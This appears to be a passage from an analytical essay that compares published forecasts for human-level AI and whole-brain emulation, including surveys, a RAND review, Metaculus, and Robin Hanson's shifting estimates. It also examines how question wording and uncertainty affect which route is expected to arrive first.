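Forecasters have seldom asked directly which route will come first. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom came close in the early 2010s, when they surveyed several groups on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors chose whole-brain emulation, compared with 46% of attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence. The groups gave very similar answers to the rest of the question.

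Conference participants could choose several approaches, and someone might choose emulation because it would teach researchers about the brain, so the 46% is not the share who expected emulation first. People who attend such conferences are also likely to have heard more about emulation than most AI researchers. The survey shows that leading AI researchers didn't take emulation seriously as a contribution, but it is weaker evidence about which approach would arrive first.

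Separate forecasts for the two routes allow an indirect comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviewed forecasts of human-level AI. It found that forecasts had moved much earlier over five years, and that those from prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. The table includes some of these alongside forecasts for emulation. Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events.

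| Forecast | Date made | Question and condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Early 2010s | 50% chance of machines that can do most professions as well as an ordinary person | 2040 (median) |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task, if science continues undisrupted | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Same survey | 2023 | Automation of all human labour | 50% by 2116 |
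| Metaculus | 2025 | Passing tests for "weak" or "strong" general AI | About 2030 |
| Hanson | Probably early 2020s | A machine that matches or exceeds most people in every intellectual domain | 50% by 2150 |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Technologies for human emulation | Very roughly mid-century |
| Hanson's talk | Undated | Human emulation, even if it needs a very detailed model | Roughly a century |
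| Schons | 2026 | Human emulation | Likely in the next few decades |

Even in the early 2010s, these forecasts put human-level AI about ten years ahead of emulation. AI forecasts have since become earlier. In the same survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for machines better than people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Schons's forecast for emulation is not obviously earlier than Bostrom's was.

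The wording of a question can matter as much as new evidence. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for automating all labour was 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. Some delay is reasonable because employers need time to adopt new machines, but 69 years suggests that many respondents hadn't thought about the two questions together. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift its answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Small differences between forecasts of AI and emulation are therefore very weak evidence about which will come first.

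Emulation forecasts also depend heavily on assumptions about the brain. After the 2008 roadmap, Sandberg built a statistical model to predict when emulation would become feasible. In such a model, the computing power that emulation needs can vary ten-million-fold with the level of detail. If computers take 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, this uncertainty alone can move the date by about 47 years, most of which is lost when a forecast gives a single date such as "mid-century".

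When forecasts are very uncertain, comparing their medians can also exaggerate how certain the order is. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2045 or 2100, and emulation is equally likely to arrive in 2040, 2060 or 2080. The median for AI is 15 years earlier, 2045 rather than 2060. But if the dates are independent, AI comes first in only five of the nine combinations, or 56% of the time.

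The forecasts support the order claim, since in most of them AI that is not copied from a brain arrives well before emulation. They are almost no evidence for the strict version, because none of the questions in the table is about whether competing agents would produce the AI.

### Does Hanson still expect emulation first?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He took a similar view in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, where he gave 2150 as his median date and was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive in the next 30 years. He also guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on large language models to reach human level first. The article is undated, but he mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as demonstrations then in the news, so he probably wrote it between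 2021 and 2023.

This claim is weaker than his earlier one because he was comparing emulation only with language models, not with every kind of AI that people might build. If he gave emulation a 40% chance of being first, language models 35% and other designs 25%, emulation would be the most likely single route, but something else would still have a 60% chance of coming first.

He also seems to have become less optimistic about emulation. His earlier estimate of roughly a century pointed to the early 2100s. He counts emulations as human-level AI, so his later median of 2150 means he thought emulation probably would not arrive before then.

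Hanson attributed his caution to a mistake of his own. In 1983, as a physics graduate student, he read about impressive new AI programs, concluded that human-level AI must be near and left for Silicon Valley. He later decided that similarly impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. This is a good reason to distrust such demonstrations in emulation as well as AI. For example, Eon Systems' video of an "uploaded" fly made the company's progress look much greater than it was.

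In a more recent post, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson writes that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about the social impact of future AI. He mentions emulations alongside other AIs when discussing falling wages, but doesn't say which he expects first. His posts from September and October 2026 are mostly about culture and morality, and he doesn't appear to have published a newer comparison of the two routes.
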